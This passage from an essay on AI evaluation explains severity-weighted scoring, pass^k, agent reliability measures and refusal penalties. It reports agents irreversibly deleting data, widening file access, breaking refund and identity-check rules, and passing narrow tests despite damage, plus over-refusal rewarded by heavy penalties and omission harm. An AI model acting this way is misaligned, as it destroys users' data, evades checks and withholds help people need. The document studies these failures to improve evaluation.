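Ranking models by harm only partly matches ranking them by accuracy. In the first version, with 31 models, a severity-weighted safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 0.64 with ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. More capable models tended to be safer, but general ability explained only about 40% of the variation in safety scores. Part of the remainder must come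 from differences in the questions, and MedQA scores are now so close together that they can hardly predict anything. Isolating the effect of grading by harm would require scoring the same answers with and without severity weights.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, tests work such as legal memos, spreadsheets and nursing reports. Professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The headline figure is how often the model wins or ties. A loss could mean a slightly plainer slide deck or a dangerous misdiagnosis, so the team had other experts grade the tasks GPT-5 had lost.

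| Grade | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the human's work was better | about 48% |
| Model better | The grader disagreed that GPT-5 had lost | about 23% |

The work was therefore usable in nearly half of these losses. GPT-5 won outright on 39% of tasks, so it lost on at most 61%, and its results were catastrophic on at most 1.8% of all tasks.

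Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much money a company could save by using the model, but they note that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their figures give a rough idea of how expensive those mistakes would have to be to cancel the saving. An expert's work on a task costs $361 on average, and GPT-5's costs less than a dollar. If a company used GPT-5's work unchecked, it would save about $360 per task, and catastrophic mistakes in 1.8% of tasks would cancel the saving if each cost about $20,000. If an expert reviewed the work for $86 and redid it whenever it was worse than a human's, the company would save only about $54 per task. But if the reviewer caught nine in ten catastrophic mistakes, each remaining one would have to cost about $30,000 to cancel the saving. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that, though a rude email to a customer usually costs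 less.

Nobody graded the human experts' work on the same scale, so it isn't clear whether 1.8% is better or worse than what a company already gets. GPT-5 is also several generations old. The grading method is still useful, and evaluators could avoid a second round of grading by asking the original graders how bad each loss was.

### Success in every attempt

A single average hides how much a language model's results vary between attempts. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all of k attempts. If task j has a success rate of $p_j$ and there are T tasks, then

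$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} p_j^{\,k}$$

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average. The similarly named pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. To illustrate the difference, two agents could both pass 90% of the time, but one always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing each task on every attempt.

| | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
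|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |

A company can work around the predictable agent by giving the difficult tasks to people. The random agent suits work whose results are easy to check, such as code with good tests, because a second or third attempt will nearly always succeed.

Asking the same question repeatedly also reveals small failure rates. A model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The best score in December 2026 was 92.4%, by a competitor's model, so even the leading model occasionally gets questions wrong that it can clearly answer.

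Like a plain average, pass^k counts every failure equally. An evaluator can adapt pass^k to measure harm by reporting the share of tasks on which none of k attempts did damage.

### Severity in tests of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of an agent's reliability in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, the ability to predict its own failures, and safety. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

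Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score. They intended this, to measure reliability separately from ability, but it means the score should be read together with the pass rate. Models became much more accurate over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

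For safety, a language model reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and grades the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

The score is 1 minus the expected loss. The most capable recent models broke the fewest rules, which supports using accuracy as a rough guide to safety. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare.

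The weights count a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. An agent that does something catastrophic in 0.5% of tasks scores 0.995, while an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% scores 0.99 and looks worse. Running 26 tasks five times each also gives only 130 basic runs, too few to reliably reveal a problem that occurs once in 200. Rabanser and colleagues seem aware of the danger, because they treat safety as a separate constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide rare catastrophes.

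*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether the user can undo them, whether they affect anyone else, and whether they give someone lasting access. A program can work out the grade from a log of the actions, so no judge is needed. The scale was built for agents under outside attack, but none of these criteria is specific to attacks. *CASEL* (2026), a simulation study of agents, reports three figures together: the share of task sequences with no failed action, the share with at least one seriously harmful failure, and the average total harm.

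All of these measures need a record of what the agent did, because an agent can complete a task and still do damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 programming tasks that tend to produce this "harmful success". In one, a script empties a log file and destroys the earlier entries. In another, an agent lets every user of the computer change certain files because the instructions said that colleagues must have no trouble accessing them. About 51% of the cases involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, but this doesn't show how often agents delete data in ordinary use, because the set was chosen for harmful cases.

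*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) studied about 550 user-reported failures of coding assistants and found data loss in 31.1% and a security breach in 18.5%. It concludes that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely". However, people seldom report harmless failures, so the study shows what kinds of damage occur but not how often.

### An agent that passes 98% of its tasks

Two invented agents each attempt 10,000 office tasks. Agent 1 passes more of them but irreversibly deletes data in 0.5%.

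| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9,800 (98%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Ordinary failures | 150 | 495 |
| Irreversible deletions | 50 (0.5%) | 5 (0.05%) |

Agent 1 easily ranks first on a leaderboard, and fixing all its deletions would raise its pass rate only from 98% to 98.5%. But if deletions occur independently, someone who gives it 20 tasks a day has a more than 50% chance of at least one deletion by the end of the seventh working day.

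A benchmark of ordinary size could easily miss the problem. Agent 1 has a 47% chance of deleting nothing in 150 tasks, and the benchmark report would then show a pass rate of about 98% and no deletions.

The break-even weight is (495 − 150)/(50 − 5), or about 7.7, so Agent 2 is the better choice if a deletion is worse than about eight ordinary failures. If someone needs 20 minutes to redo a failed task, the break-even point is roughly two and a half hours of work. Permanently losing a customer database does far more harm than that. A gate that allows at most one deletion per 1,000 tasks would also reject Agent 1 and admit Agent 2.

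These counts assume that every deletion makes the task fail. If the test checks only whether the phone numbers are correct, an agent can correct them, delete an unrelated table and still pass. If 30 of Agent 1's 50 deletions happened that way, its pass rate would rise to 98.3%, and an evaluator who graded only the failures would find 20 deletions. Comparing the whole system before and after each task would reveal all 50.

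### What a benchmark can't know about deployment

Which of the two agents is better depends on facts outside the test. A company that copies its data every hour might recover from a deletion in 20 minutes, about the time lost to one ordinary failure, and would do better with Agent 1. A company without backups would do better with Agent 2. No single severity weight in the benchmark can be right for both companies.

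Grading actions by whether they can be undone helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* defines an action as reversible if the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state, so reversibility depends on the environment as well as the action. For example, the test environment may keep old versions of files when the customer's system doesn't.

A benchmark can instead publish the counts in the table above, describe what the agent did in each harmful case, and let readers choose the weights. Both companies can use an entry such as "deleted a table it had no reason to touch, 50 times in 10,000 tasks", because each can apply its own weight or compare the break-even weight with its own experience. Publishing the counts takes the benchmark's developers little extra work once they have graded the failures, and they can still publish the pass rate for anyone who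 prefers it.

This reply has limits. Readers can't separate errors that the developers grouped together, so a count of "data loss" doesn't much help someone who cares only about medical records. The mix of tasks also matters, because an agent that never handles databases in the test has no chance to delete one. And many readers will look only at the first column of a leaderboard.

The grades can be unreliable too. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between different language models on absolute scores was only 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a judge that grades severity from scratch is that arbitrary, its counts aren't very informative. The approach in NOHARM is safer because physicians grade each possible error once and the language model only has to spot it.

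### Penalties that reward refusal

Heavy penalties for wrong answers can make declining every question the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining scores 0. A model that is right 80% of the time, and can't tell which answers are wrong, has an expected score of −1 per question, so it would do better by declining them all. When AA-Omniscience appeared, a program that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues mention this, but add that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Models might decline more often if developers trained them on such a score.

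Refusing can also do harm, as the NOHARM control that recommended nothing shows. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on the harm caused by what they said (commission) and by what they left out (omission). Higher scores mean more harm.

| Model | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

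If only harmful statements counted, GPT-5.2 would rank first of these four models, but it ranks third on omissions, behind Mistral Large, which made the most harmful statements. Claude Opus also did the grading, so its own good results are somewhat suspect, but a bias toward itself wouldn't explain the difference between the other models.

The remedy is to give refusal a cost as well. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and declining loses r. Answering then pays when p − (1 − p)L > −r, which means

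$$p > \frac{L - r}{1 + L}$$

With L = 9 and r = 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If the penalty for declining, r, rises to 1 point, the threshold falls to 80%, and at 4 points it falls to 50%. Declining a question about chest pain without telling the person to seek help might deserve nearly the same penalty as a wrong answer, while declining a question about a stranger's birthday should carry no penalty. The evaluator again needs to know how the model will be used. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers so that each reader can choose L and r.

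### Reporting capability and safety apart

Some evaluators would rather keep the pass rate as it is and measure safety in a separate test, and for many purposes they are right. Someone who wants to know whether models can now do a kind of work at all, or how fast they are improving, needs a number that means the same thing every year. Calculating the pass rate, like calculating WER, requires no judgement about harm, so laboratories can compare their results. A severity-weighted score can rise because a model became more skilful or more careful, and the score alone doesn't show which. When evaluators test whether a model could help an attacker break into a network, one success in ten attempts is alarming, and how the other nine failed hardly matters.

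Separate reporting works badly when the safety results come from different tasks. Most safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an agent that refuses them all can still delete a database while trying to help. The two agents in the example would probably score the same on such a test. Accidental harm shows up during ordinary work, so evaluators have to count it in the same runs that produce the pass rate, even if they report the two figures separately.

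The second column matters more when no one checks the agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable when it works on its own. A programmer who approves each command can prevent a deletion. An agent that works unattended overnight has no one to stop it, so its users should care more about the number of deletions than about a few extra points in the pass rate.
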